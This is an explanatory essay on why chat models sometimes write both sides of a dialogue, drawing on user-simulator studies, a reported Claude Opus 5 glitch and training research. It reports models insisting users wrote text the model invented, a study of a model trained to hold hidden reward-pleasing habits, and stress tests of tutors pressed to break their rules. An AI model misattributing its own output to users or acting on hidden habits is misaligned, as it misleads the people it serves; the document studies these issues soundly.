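The chat version predicted real users better than the base model did, so training it as an assistant hadn't removed the ability. The comparison somewhat favours the chat version, because the researchers had tuned the prompts for the chat models and little of a base model's training text is in the chat format. UserLM-8b was far better than both. Naous and colleagues trained it from the base model, and got worse results when they started from a chat version. They conclude that a base model is neutral and that developers can train it towards either role.

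Assistants that play users tend to slip back into helping. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A real person who needed the answer couldn't give it. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering in only 39% of 2,000 cases, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real person had, scoring 1.4 out of 100 on this measure, compared with 63.5 for UserLM-8b.

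Such a helpful user makes a chatbot look better than it is. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Realism may not account for the whole difference, since UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't part of the original task. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

A model playing the user can also write both sides. In *LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024), a model received a description of a person with a goal and had to write that person's messages to a chatbot, one at a time. Sometimes it answered its own question and wrote the entire dialogue at once, at a rate of about 5.5% for GPT-4 and Llama 2, 6% for Mixtral and 69% for Vicuna.

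This is the fractions case in reverse, because the model had the human's part and added the assistant's. Tamoyan and colleagues detected these replies by searching for the markers of a chat format, so they would have missed a script with other labels. Vicuna's marker was a plain-text label for the human, which may have made the label easier to write by accident, but the study didn't test this. The models are also too old for us to infer much about current ones from the rates.

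Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the two roles inside a model. They had Qwen3.5-9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. For each reflection they recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, at the first token. They then subtracted the assistant's activations from the user's and averaged the differences over all the conversations D:

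v = (1/|D|) Σ (h(d, user) − h(d, assistant))

Here h(d, user) is the model's activations when it reflects on conversation d as the user. The conversation's topic should largely cancel out because both reflections concern the same conversation. The remainder, v, is the role vector, a direction in the model's activations that should correspond to being the user rather than the assistant.

Next they added v to the activations while the model wrote requests to an assistant, without telling it to act like a user. The requests were rated from 1 to 5 for how much they resembled real users' messages. Adding the vector raised the average from 1.51 to 3.76, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.05. When requesting help with flat-pack furniture, for example, the model wrote two short sentences with the vector added and a paragraph of detailed instructions with it subtracted. The vector also pointed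 weakly away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits the researchers checked, such as being cooperative.

A stronger push towards the user role didn't reliably make the model a better user. When it played a struggling mathematics student, its writing became more like that of real students, but it overdid the struggling:

| | Messages expressing doubt | Messages with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 33.7% | 9.7% |
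| Model without the vector | 39.4% | 12.7% |
| Model with the vector at full strength | 57.2% | 24.7% |

When no vector was added, activity along this direction also faded as conversations went on, which fits how simulated users tend to drift back towards writing like the assistant.

Jeong and colleagues worked mainly with one fairly small model and used other models as judges. Their vector also comes from reflections about being a user, so it may not match what happens when a model writes after a real user marker. Still, a single vector shifted the model's style towards the user or the assistant without further training, so the model must already have been able to write in the user's style.

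This ability explains how a model can write a realistic mistake for the scripted pupil in the fractions lesson, and how it can write a plausible user message after failing to produce its end-of-turn token. It doesn't explain why a model does either without being asked, because a model that asks its question and stops has the same ability. ChatGPT-4, for example, could presumably have written the student's treatment decisions in the asthma simulations, yet all 360 runs were interactive. When a model writes the user's lines unasked, something else must make continuing more likely than stopping, and the prompt is the easiest candidate to test.

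## When does a model treat a message as a text to be continued?

A chat model can treat a message as an unfinished text when the message looks like the start of a document and little in the input suggests that a person is waiting for an answer. The best evidence comes from Claude Opus 5, which in the summer of 2026 sometimes responded to three dashes with a short story, a technical specification or a message that a user might have written. In all 24 attempts where the system prompt mentioned a user and a chat, the model asked what the person meant.

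### A reply to three dashes

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (Simon Willison, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Three days later, people on X began posting strange replies from it. One poster traced them to a divider made of spaced dashes. Some of the replies opened with a bare colon, as if continuing someone else's sentence, and the poster guessed that the model took the user's turn to be unfinished.

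The next day a blogger published measurements of the effect in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* on Austin's Nerdy Things (2026). The blogger had sent the model "---" with no system prompt and received a story of 10,601 characters. For the full study, the blogger made 649 calls through Amazon Bedrock, which gives programmers access to various companies' models, and 720 through Anthropic's own API.

One early batch of 72 calls compared short messages by the average length of the reply:

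| Message | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| ## | 1,849 |
| Ten dashes | 1,399 |
| --- | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
| === | 464 |
| Three asterisks | 254 |
| An HTML tag for a horizontal line, a vertical bar, "...", "1." or ">" | 84 to 223 |
| -- | 96 |
| - | 91 |
| hi | 34 |

Reply length roughly indicates what the model was doing, because pointing out that a message looks empty takes only a sentence or two. The averages hide wide variation, though, and ten identical calls with "---" produced replies of between 17 and 4,867 tokens. All ten ended with "end_turn", as a scripted session would, so even the longest gave no signal that software could flag.

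The blogger concluded that the trigger was Markdown, a way of formatting plain text with punctuation, but this doesn't explain all the results. In Markdown, "##" starts a heading and "---" draws a line across the page, while "--" has no special meaning. However, ">" starts a quotation and "1." starts a list, and neither led the model to write a document. "===" means nothing in standard Markdown without a line of text above it, yet it seemed to trigger the effect. Since each message was sent fewer than five times on average, a single long reply could also account for some of the smaller averages, such as the 254 tokens for three asterisks.

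The phrase "see the below —" also set off the behaviour, though it contains no Markdown. Like "##" and "---", it is normally followed by more text. A rule based on this is looser than the blogger's, and it doesn't explain why the HTML tag had no effect.

### Picking up in the middle of a word

Some replies began partway through a word or clause, for instance with "'d like you to write". The blogger thought a piece of the hidden chat template might have leaked into the reply, or the model might have been continuing the user's text.

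To tell these explanations apart, the blogger sent a message that resembled the start of a web page's source file, where the writer lists settings such as the layout and title. Its first line was "---" and its second was "layout: post". The replies began with pieces such as "_id", "_title" and "_categories". Added to the message's last word, these make "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories", all plausible names for further settings. A fixed fragment of a template would not fit the user's last word so neatly, so the blogger dropped the first explanation.

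The results count against another explanation that the blogger didn't discuss, though they don't rule it out. The software might have left out the marker that opens the assistant turn, which would also make the model continue the user's text, as Hugging Face warns. In that case, the model should have continued ordinary prose too, and it didn't. When the message was "The quick brown fo", all 12 replies pointed out that it seemed to have been cut off. When the message had "---" on one line and "title: The Carto" on the next, the model supplied the rest of a title, such as "The Cartographer's Confession". Both messages stop in the middle of a word, so the difference must lie in how the model read them, unless the software handled them differently for some unidentified reason.

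The model also used whatever clues the fragment contained. Given the heading "# The Cartographer of", it completed the title with something missing or unmade, such as "Absence" or "Unwritten", in 10 of 12 attempts. Given "# The Lighthouse Keeper of", it never did this in 12 attempts and named real coastal towns instead. The blogger thought the difference depended on whether the person in the title makes representations, as a cartographer or archivist does, or makes objects. Whether or not that is right, the titles show the model predicting what a particular document would contain, even though nobody had asked for one.

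### Mentioning a user

The most useful part of the study varied the system prompt while keeping the user's message as "---". These runs used Anthropic's API, some with thinking switched on, which lets the model reason in private before it replies.

| System prompt | Thinking | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Range reported | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| None | On | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Off | 9 of 12 |
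| "You are a helpful assistant." | On | 1 of 12 |
| A line introducing Claude and mentioning a user and a messaging interface | Not given separately | 0 of 24 |

Neither telling the model that it was a helpful assistant nor turning on thinking made much difference by itself. Doing both nearly eliminated the documents, and Austin's Nerdy Things gives a probability of 0.003 for a difference that large arising by chance. The blogger suggests that reasoning helps only when the model has some reason to consider whether it is in a conversation. This is plausible, but an earlier test on Bedrock suggested that thinking could be enough by itself. With no system prompt, setting the thinking effort to its maximum cut the average reply from 2,794 tokens to 209. However, each average came from only four calls, and the maximum setting may allow more reasoning than the setting used in the later runs.

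The longer system prompt, which mentioned a user and a messaging interface, had the clearest effect. The model produced no documents in 24 attempts with it, so the upper limit on the true rate is about 12% at 95% confidence, well below any rate the model showed with no system prompt. This comparison can't isolate which words mattered, because the longer prompt named the model as Claude, called it an AI assistant and described the situation, while the short one said only "You are a helpful assistant". The blogger thinks the effect came from the mention of a user and a conversation. A fairer test would add only "You are chatting with a user" to the short prompt.

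One run with thinking switched off went wrong in another way. The model began its visible reply with reasoning that should have been private, correctly noting that the message was empty and that it should ask for clarification. By character 1,488 it had drafted a good two-sentence reply, but it went on for thousands of characters, mostly in very short lines, 27 of which were just "Done." After character 5,333 it finally described itself as stuck in a loop and gave the reply it had already drafted. A model can therefore recognise that a message is empty and still fail to stop at the right place.

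Opus 5 ran the study's tests and drafted the analysis of its own fault, which is an unusual weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reviewed the work and rejected two of the findings, and the blogger mostly directed the work. All of this took a few hours. The choice of what counted as a document may also have affected the results, especially since 10.7% of the calls to Anthropic's API ended in a refusal, with most or all of the text withheld. Nearly all the refusals came in tests with unfinished documents, so some of the document counts could be too low. But the blogger published the test programs and every raw reply, so anyone can redo the counts.

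### Users who never wrote anything

The replies to "see the below —" are closer to the scripted tutoring session, because in many of them the model wrote the user's words. *What Claude Saw Below* (2026), by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student in social psychology at the City University of New York, describes several hundred replies to this phrase and its variants. The phrase had spread widely through a post on X on 29 July.

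The model answered Nicholls's first attempt normally, pointing out that no file or text had arrived. A second attempt with the same words produced an accurate short biography of Nicholls's late father. One later reply was a request to make a story about a duck darker and more mature, which reads like something a person would send to a chatbot. Another was a dialogue between "Human" and "Assistant" about a paper Nicholls had helped write. Nicholls had the app's memory feature on, so the model's input contained notes about their work and family, and these kept turning up in the replies.

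Some invented messages were written in the first person, as if by Nicholls. In one, "Luke" had been awake for 31 hours and wanted help with a paper that was diagnosing its own author. Nicholls studies delusions linked to AI, which probably explains the subject. The facts in these messages were often right but the style was wrong. Nicholls suspects this was because the app's memory held summaries instead of Nicholls's actual messages. The model was apparently working from a description of a user, much as it does with the description of a student in the fractions prompt.

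The LessWrong discussion *Opus 5 Glitch Text* contains longer examples. One participant used a reworded prompt, mostly "see the transcript below", and got a conversation of 28 numbered turns in which a user and an assistant discuss what the user should tell a therapist. The user hesitates, gives in on some points, says it is two in the morning and goes to bed. This is a complete scripted session except for the missing set-up prompt. The prompt's wording explains much of this, since it refers to a transcript. The post's author likewise got a proof by writing "see the math proof below" and a story by writing "see the story below".

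The models often went on to attribute the strange text to the user. When Nicholls asked follow-up questions, the model insisted that Nicholls had written it. The LessWrong author had the same experience and took it as a sign that the model had been continuing the user's prompt. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the odd text looks like the material that "see the below —" referred to. A model that judges authorship partly by content could conclude that the user had supplied it, even with the markers in the right places. Many models in Li and colleagues' experiments were poor at reporting which turn a message was in, so this mistake could happen without a software fault. Neither Nicholls nor the LessWrong author gives a count of how often it happened.

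Austin's Nerdy Things describes two cases in which the same confusion occurred within a single reply. In one, the model wrote a message from someone learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother. The message broke off at "Am I". The model then produced a tag that normally opens its private reasoning, and reasoned that the user's message had been cut short and that the user was probably about to ask "Am I being ridiculous?" It finished with sensible advice about the dough. The model had invented the message and then attributed it to a real user. Leaked tags like this one appeared in about 1% of the replies.

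### Who could reproduce it

The phrase worked much more often for some people than for others. One participant in the LessWrong discussion got the behaviour in about 70% of attempts after copying the dash correctly. Another failed more than 30 times on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, then succeeded through the API with both Opus 5 and Fable, another Claude model. A third compared accounts on the same payment plan and suspected that Anthropic's routing of requests prevented some of them from ever showing the effect. The post's author and Nicholls both found that the phrase also worked on Opus 4.8, the previous version.

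These reports cast doubt on the blogger's claim that chatbots with a normal system prompt were safe. Anthropic's website supplies a system prompt, yet both Nicholls and the first people to post on X got the strange replies there. The 24 clean results were all for "---", and a system prompt that prevents strange replies to three dashes may not prevent them for a phrase that explicitly indicates more text will follow. Nicholls's memory notes might also have contributed by giving the model more material to build a document from, but many other people reported that the trick failed with memory on.

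The behaviour soon became harder to produce. Nicholls couldn't trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, although Opus 4.8 still worked better, and some people on LessWrong reported that the phrase no longer worked on the website. Nicholls thought Anthropic might have fixed it. Anthropic had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote, and doesn't seem to have explained the glitch since. Nobody seems to have published repeats of the blogger's tests on later Claude models, so it is unclear whether a change in training, a change in the website's software or something else reduced the effect.

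### Were these other people's messages?

Many of the invented messages were so specific that some readers thought they came from real users. The LessWrong poster suspected this at first, but later decided that the model was filling in an incomplete prompt. A leak would be far more serious than a strange reply, since people tell chatbots about their health, families and work.

Nicholls can't rule out a leak but considers it extremely unlikely. The supposed users wrote with Claude's habits, including frequent use of "genuinely" and "load-bearing". The replies also mixed in details from Nicholls's life that could hardly have come from a stranger's conversation. Models are trained on a great many user messages, so they could produce such text without a leak. The millions of requests that models invented for Magpie are strong evidence of this.

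These arguments are strongest against the idea that the software accidentally passed one customer's live conversation to another. They are weaker against the idea that the model was repeating messages memorised in training. Barbero and colleagues did find near copies of training examples in what OLMo 2 wrote after a user marker. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noticed that the invented conversations often involved mental illness, flattery or attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and suggested that they reflected safety training. Another replied that people are more likely to post disturbing outputs than recipes. Settling the question would require comparing the outputs with Anthropic's training data, which isn't public.

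An earlier bug in Claude's deep research feature had raised the same fear but turned out to have a different cause. The feature has several agents search the web and write up a topic. A user who asked about the causes of the First World War noticed that one research task's title continued into unrelated text about system updates. The user repeated the request many times and got a long or irrelevant title in 5–10% of cases. Most of the additions were broken pieces of HTML, but one was a discussion of where to learn Hebrew calligraphy in Sydney, including an assistant's questions about the learner's experience.

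The user reported this to Anthropic as a possible leak of other people's prompts. Anthropic replied that it was not a privacy leak. It said the app's progress display was showing the research agents' internal context, including the system prompt, and the unrelated requests were sample queries that Anthropic staff had written to teach the model how to behave. On this account, the requests were already in the agents' input, and the fault was in what the app displayed.

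That explanation is hard to apply to Opus 5. The blogger's calls with no system prompt contained no sample queries that the software could display by mistake, and the replies to "layout: post" depended on the last word of the message. The two bugs looked alike to users because both produced convincing requests that the users hadn't made. A reader can't tell from such a request alone whether the model invented it, remembered it or received it in its instructions.

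### What this means for set-up prompts

Opus 5's strange replies came from messages that seemed to be missing their main part. The fractions prompt is complete, which limits how far the Opus 5 case can explain a scripted tutoring session. If the model were continuing the fractions prompt the way it continued "layout: post", its reply should begin with another rule for the tutor or the next line of the lesson plan. Reply B, the scripted lesson, begins with a greeting to the student, so the model has treated the teacher's instructions as finished and written something that follows from them. Opus 5 also answered "hi" and a broken-off sentence normally, so most messages evidently don't set off the behaviour.

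The results for the system prompt seem more relevant. "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are a patient maths tutor" both give the model a role without mentioning anyone it is talking to. With the first prompt and thinking off, 9 of 12 replies were still documents. The fractions prompt mentions a student, but only in the third person, and the Portuguese pizza bot's prompt described its customer similarly. Each of these inputs would make sense as part of a document with no second participant.

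Some set-up prompts also look more like an unfinished document than the fractions prompt does. Teachers often paste in instructions with Markdown headings, and a few end with an empty heading such as "## Session 1" or with the label "Tutor:". These endings give the model text to complete as well as a role to play. The Opus 5 study doesn't include prompts like these, so we can only guess at their effect.

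Researchers could use the blogger's method for a direct test. They could take the fractions prompt, add an empty "## Lesson" heading to half the copies, and then add "The student is in this chat and will type their own answers" to half of each group. They would then count how many replies to each of the four versions contain an invented student. If the heading makes invented students more common mainly when the line about the student is missing, the model is probably treating the prompt as a document to complete. If only the line about the student matters, ambiguity is the more likely cause.

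## What does it show about how models interpret instructions?

We can learn fairly little from a scripted session alone about how a model interpreted its instructions, because at least three causes could produce the same script. The prompt may be ambiguous, in which case a sample lesson is a fair response. The model may be continuing a text in which the tutor is only one of the characters. Or its training may have rewarded complete lessons over opening messages. More than one cause may contribute to the same reply, but they predict different results when the prompt changes. The evidence so far favours ambiguity or continuation in a few cases, and nobody seems to have tested the training explanation on scripted sessions.

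### Describing a lesson and asking for one to begin

"The tutor asks the student one question at a time" describes an activity, while "Ask me the first question" requests that it begin. A reader can act on a description by writing a text that fits it, as a novelist does with a plot outline, or by taking a turn, as a player does after hearing the rules of a card game. In the game, the description comes true as the other players take their turns. Reply B, the full scripted lesson, fits the first reading of the fractions prompt, and reply A, the single question, fits the second. Judged by the words alone, reply B shows more of what the prompt describes, because reply A ends before the tutor has had a chance to wait or give a hint.

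People usually use the situation to work out what response someone wants. A supply teacher who finds the fractions text on the classroom desk starts teaching, and a scriptwriter who gets it from a producer writes a scene. A chat model receives the same words with much less information about the situation. If the text is in the system prompt, the model's input may contain nothing from a student.

The best evidence for ambiguity is that small edits to the prompt can stop the scripts. In the pizza-bot thread, people stopped them by making the speakers' names match or by stating that this was a conversation, without changing the model or its training. If ambiguity is the main cause, scripts should become rare once the prompt identifies the reader as the student, and more common when the wording fits a request for a sample conversation.

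The main weakness of this account is that it explains why a script is a possible response but not why the model produced one. Most people who open a chat window and describe a tutor presumably want to be taught, and a model trained on many chats should favour that reading. A person who thinks a teacher wants a sample lesson will also usually introduce it as one, but reply B opens by greeting the pupil. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model started teaching and then carried on.

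### What developers want from an unclear request

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. These documents help us judge whether a script was a mistake, but they can't explain why a model wrote it, because both companies admit that their models fall short of the descriptions.

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the model plays only one participant in a conversation, the assistant. This doesn't quite rule out reply B, which is formally a single message from the assistant. But OpenAI also wants the model to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate.

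Whether a model should ask questions before answering depends on the request. If someone wants to know the popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to correct the assumption. But if someone wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the model should first ask about him, because a generic card wouldn't be much use. Only the writer knows which memories belong in the card, just as only the pupil in the fractions lesson knows how they would add 1/2 and 1/3. A model that completes either one alone has to fill in the person's part with something invented or bland.

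By this standard reply A is the safer guess, and a rough calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that a pupil is waiting, c_B the cost of giving that pupil a finished script, and c_A the cost of giving a single question to a teacher who wanted a sample. Starting the lesson has the lower expected cost when

p × c_B > (1 − p) × c_A

A disappointed teacher has to send one more message, while a disappointed pupil has already seen the answer and can't attempt the question afresh. If the pupil's loss is four times the teacher's, reply A is the better guess whenever p is above 1/5. Reply A also serves as a clarifying question, since a teacher who wanted something else will notice immediately and can say so.

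The *Model Spec* includes an example of a maths tutor whose set-up prompt leaves the model little room to script both sides. The developer tells the model that it is playing the tutor and that the user is a 9th-grade algebra student, and asks for hints one step at a time. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the tutor takes one step and ends with a question. OpenAI included the example to show how a tutor should handle a student who orders it to ignore its instructions, so it isn't evidence about turn-taking. But unlike the fractions prompt, the tutor prompt explicitly identifies the user as the student.

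OpenAI's advice is less clear when the user hasn't written anything. By default, the model should assume it is in an interactive setting, which favours reply A. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model used through the API can't know whether there is an end user apart from the developer. When a program will process the output, the model should deliver exactly what the developer requested without asking about ambiguities. A model that assumed a program would process its reply to a lone system prompt would have some reason to write the whole lesson. The default should still apply here, because nothing in the fractions prompt suggests that a program will process the reply.

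Anthropic gives similar advice in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which says its Claude models should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Reply B arguably errs in both directions. It takes the third-person wording literally, as a statement about two characters, and it writes far more than a tutor's opening move.

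Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they count needless questions during simple agentic tasks as a fault. They also distinguish a person who just wants working code from one who wants to become a better programmer, whom Claude may serve badly by doing all the work. A pupil with a tutor is nearly always in the second person's position, so the model has a reason to let the pupil answer even without an instruction to do so.

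OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 advice on guessing and asking is probably still a fair guide.

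Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The fractions prompt is a small example of a difficult case, because its wording allows two replies and a model has to choose between them from what it can infer about who is there.

### One character among several

The continuation account instead treats the model as a simulator, which takes a text and produces a plausible continuation. The pseudonymous writer janus set out this view in *Simulators* (2022), arguing that people were confusing language models with the characters in their output. The essay calls these characters "simulacra", products of the simulation. On this view, the simulator can produce a tutor or a student equally well, and neither side of the conversation belongs to it. The essay came out shortly before ChatGPT and mostly concerns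 models with little training as assistants.

In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) make a similar proposal for chatbots, that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object before answering questions about it, but a model may not have picked anything. If the player gives up and has the model generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. They conclude that the model is better described as maintaining many possible characters at once, which the conversation gradually narrows down.

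The fractions prompt may work the same way. A live tutor and the tutor in a written lesson could both open with "Hello! Today we'll practise adding fractions" and then ask for 1/2 + 1/3. After that question, the reply may still fit either one, and the next token determines whether the real pupil gets a turn. If so, the model had not chosen an interpretation of the prompt before it started writing.

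Anthropic's current version of the idea, the 2026 persona account by Marks and colleagues, treats the assistant as more settled, as one character that post-training has refined. An earlier experiment shows how closely such a character can be tied to the chat format. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Claude Haiku that other researchers had trained to have some odd habits. According to invented documents, the models that score replies during training would rate these habits highly.

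Lindsey and colleagues found a feature, a pattern of activity inside the model, that represented these habits. It was active for all 100 short messages they formatted as a dialogue between "Human" and "Assistant", but for only one of the same messages without that format. The format alone was evidently enough to bring up information about a particular character, even when the message had nothing to do with the character's habits.

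The continuation account is strongest when the assistant has nobody to talk to. Claude Opus 5 often wrote documents in response to three dashes, and the pizza bot wrote its dialogue before the learner had sent a message. If continuation is the main cause, whether a model writes a script should depend on whether the whole input looks more like a document or a live chat, even when the request means the same thing. Scripts should also tend to end where a lesson would naturally end. Reply B fits this because it stops after the right answer and the congratulations, but a good sample lesson would stop there too.

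The account can accommodate almost any result, which is a serious difficulty. Reply A is also a continuation, and after post-training it should usually be the most likely one. Explaining reply B this way requires identifying which features of the input make a document more likely than a chat. The Opus 5 experiments suggest some, such as an unfinished heading or no mention of a user, but the fractions prompt has no unfinished heading.

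The Haiku experiment also creates a problem for this explanation. If the chat format brings up the assistant character so reliably, the model shouldn't easily lose track of which character it is playing. Defenders can reply that the assistant is still the speaker and is writing a play. But if the assistant writes a play because the prompt seems to call for one, it has interpreted the prompt, and this explanation becomes hard to distinguish from the one based on ambiguity.

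OpenAI's 2025 document used "model" and "assistant" almost interchangeably, but the 2026 revision calls the model GPT, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The new name doesn't settle whether the assistant is the model itself or a character the model plays.

### A habit of finishing the job

The incentives account attributes the behavior to training. Suppose a judge sees the fractions prompt and one reply, and scores the reply. Reply B contains a complete lesson with correct mathematics and a good hint. Reply A is useful mostly because of what happens next, which the judge never sees. If judges often prefer the fuller reply, reinforcement learning will make full replies more likely, and the habit may spread to prompts where the person wanted to take part.

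There is good evidence that chat models tend to answer too early. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that existing tests pose in a single message, including programming, mathematics and summarising, and split each into pieces called shards. The first shard gave the general aim and the others added details. A second model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The researchers didn't tell the tested models that more information was coming, but the models could ask for it.

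Across 15 models, six types of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models performed on average 39% worse than when they received the whole task at once. The rewriting didn't cause the drop, since the models did nearly as well with all the shards in a single message as with the original wording. Their best runs were somewhat worse, but reliability changed more, with the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task roughly doubling.

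Laban and colleagues identified premature answers as one of the causes. Models scored an average of about 31 out of 100 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and about 64 when they waited until the last fifth. The comparison isn't controlled, since tasks that invite early answers may differ from the rest. But in their replies, the models made assumptions about details the user hadn't yet given, and they often kept those assumptions after the user supplied the real details. Models that reasoned before replying had the same problem. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for models from late 2026.

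A scripted lesson looks like an extreme version of this. The model needs something only the pupil can provide, and it makes that up instead of asking and stopping. The analogy is limited because the models in Laban and colleagues' study guessed at facts to finish a task for the user. They weren't writing messages in the user's voice, and the study didn't count cases in which they did.

If scoring single replies causes the habit, scoring whole conversations should weaken it. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, describes a training method that does this. For each candidate reply, the software lets the model and a simulated user continue for a few turns, and it judges the reply by how the conversation turns out. In simplified form, the score is

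score(y) = E[R(c, y, f)]

Here c is the conversation so far, y is the candidate reply, f is the turns that might follow, and E is the average over several simulated futures. R combines task success with an interactivity rating and subtracts a penalty for length. A question that looks unhelpful by itself can now score highly if it leads to a better result two turns later.

Wu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and tested it on writing documents, programming and mathematics. On average, it performed the tasks 18.5% better than the methods they compared it with, and its interactivity was rated 46.3% higher. The training had rewarded interactivity directly, so the second result is less surprising. A study with 201 real users provides a better check. Their satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%.

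On a set of questions from another source, the trained model asked for clarification on about half of the ambiguous ones, compared with about one in six for the original model. But the trained model also asked more often when a question was already clear, a fault that OpenAI and Anthropic both warn about.

For the fractions lesson, such training should favour reply A if R measures whether the pupil can add fractions by the end. After reply A, the simulated pupil can answer the question, make a mistake and use the hint, whereas reply B leaves the pupil nothing to do. However, R could just as easily measure whether the conversation contains a correct answer, in which case reply B would score well immediately. Looking ahead therefore helps only if R rewards the pupil's own work. Wu and colleagues didn't measure scripted sessions, so the effect on them is a prediction.

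*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on tutors. It adapts fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many generated inputs. One model plays a user who has a plausible reason to push against the rules of a role, such as a student with an assignment due in an hour. Another judges whether the model under test keeps to its instructions. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, Gemma4-31B-it and Claude Haiku 4.5 in five roles, including a tutor and a job interviewer, with 240 conversations for each of the 15 combinations of model and role.

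Failures were concentrated where the role required a model to withhold help the user was asking for, such as a complete solution. This fits a trained habit of giving people the finished product. The method is designed to find difficult users, so it can't show how often a tutor fails with an ordinary pupil. A model that gives in to these users is also pleasing the person it is talking to, whereas no one has demanded an answer from a model that writes reply B.

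Ghate and colleagues say a tutor clearly breaches its rules when it gives a complete solution that removes the need for the student to reason. Reply B would probably count as a breach, because it works through to 5/6. But a judge applying that rule would also count a tutor who simply announces the answer, so the number of breaches wouldn't show whether any tutor had invented the student's replies.

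In the asthma simulations, ChatGPT-4 took turns properly but often gave its feedback too early. This raises a further doubt about incentives, because a habit of finishing may lead a model to reveal too much in its own turn without leading it to write the user's. If incentives are the main cause of scripts, models trained only on single replies should write more of them than models trained on whole conversations, and small changes in wording should matter less. Nobody seems to have compared two models that differ only in this part of their training.

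### Four versions of the fractions prompt

Small changes to the fractions prompt could help distinguish between the accounts. The table shows what each account would most naturally predict, compared with the original wording. janus, Shanahan and the other researchers did not make these predictions, and a defender of any account might adjust them.

| Change to the prompt | Ambiguity | Continuation | Incentives |
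|---|---|---|---|
| "You" replaces "the tutor" | Fewer scripts | Slightly fewer | Little change |
| A new sentence says that the student is in the chat and will type the answers | Almost no scripts | Far fewer | Somewhat fewer |
| A new sentence asks for an example dialogue | Nearly always a script | Nearly always a script | Nearly always a script |
| The prompt is in the system turn and the first user message is empty | Slightly more scripts | Many more | Little change |

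Replacing "the tutor" with "you" gives "You ask the student one question at a time, wait, and give a hint if the answer is wrong." This makes it clear that the model is the tutor, but the student is still in the third person. The evidence for the effect of this change is indirect. The prompt for the asthma simulations used "you ask me" and produced no apparent scripts, but "me" may have mattered more than "you", since it puts the student in the conversation. "You are a helpful assistant" also addressed Opus 5 directly, but by itself it did little to stop the documents. Addressing the model as "you" is therefore probably not always enough.

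Adding a sentence about a student who will type the answers is the change with the best evidence behind it. A system prompt that mentioned a user stopped the Opus 5 documents, and one of the pizza-bot fixes worked in a similar way. But two of the accounts predict much the same result, because the added sentence makes the request clearer and also makes the whole input look less like a document.

If the model still writes both sides after the user adds "I am the student, please begin", that is evidence against ambiguity as the cause. If it no longer does, the cause could have been either ambiguity or the model's tendency to continue the text. To separate the two, researchers would need to change how the input looks without changing its meaning, for example by adding a lesson heading.

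When the prompt is changed to request an example, all three accounts predict a script, which is now the right answer. This version is still useful as a comparison because scripts that people request will often have a title, speaker labels or an introductory line. If the unrequested scripts look the same from their first words, the model probably treated the original prompt as a request for a sample. If they begin exactly like reply A and differ only after the first question mark, continuation is more likely.

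Researchers with access to the model's probabilities could give it the start of the reply, up to "What is 1/2 + 1/3?", and record the probability that the next token is the end-of-turn token. If that probability is 0.95 with the original prompt, at most about 5% of the replies that reach this point could continue with an invented student. If the model writes scripts far more often than that, most of the scripts must come from replies that differ before this point.

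The pizza bot is the nearest real case to an empty first message, and it favours continuation only weakly. The English prompt worked normally, so the lack of a message can't have been enough by itself. Testing the empty message with both the original and the "you" version would show whether the two changes reinforce each other.

The experiment can be small. If the original prompt produced scripts 30% of the time and a new version 10%, about 62 replies to each would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the original and the four new versions would take about 310 replies. Researchers would need more if scripts were rarer, and a model that almost never writes them with the original prompt would be a poor choice for the test.

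Testing the incentives account is harder because researchers would have to change the training rather than the prompt. They would have to train two copies of the same model, one with scores for single replies and the other with scores for whole conversations, and give both the same prompts. They would also need to keep the copies similar in general ability, or a difference in scripts might only mean that one had become better at following instructions.

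### A different reading or a failure?

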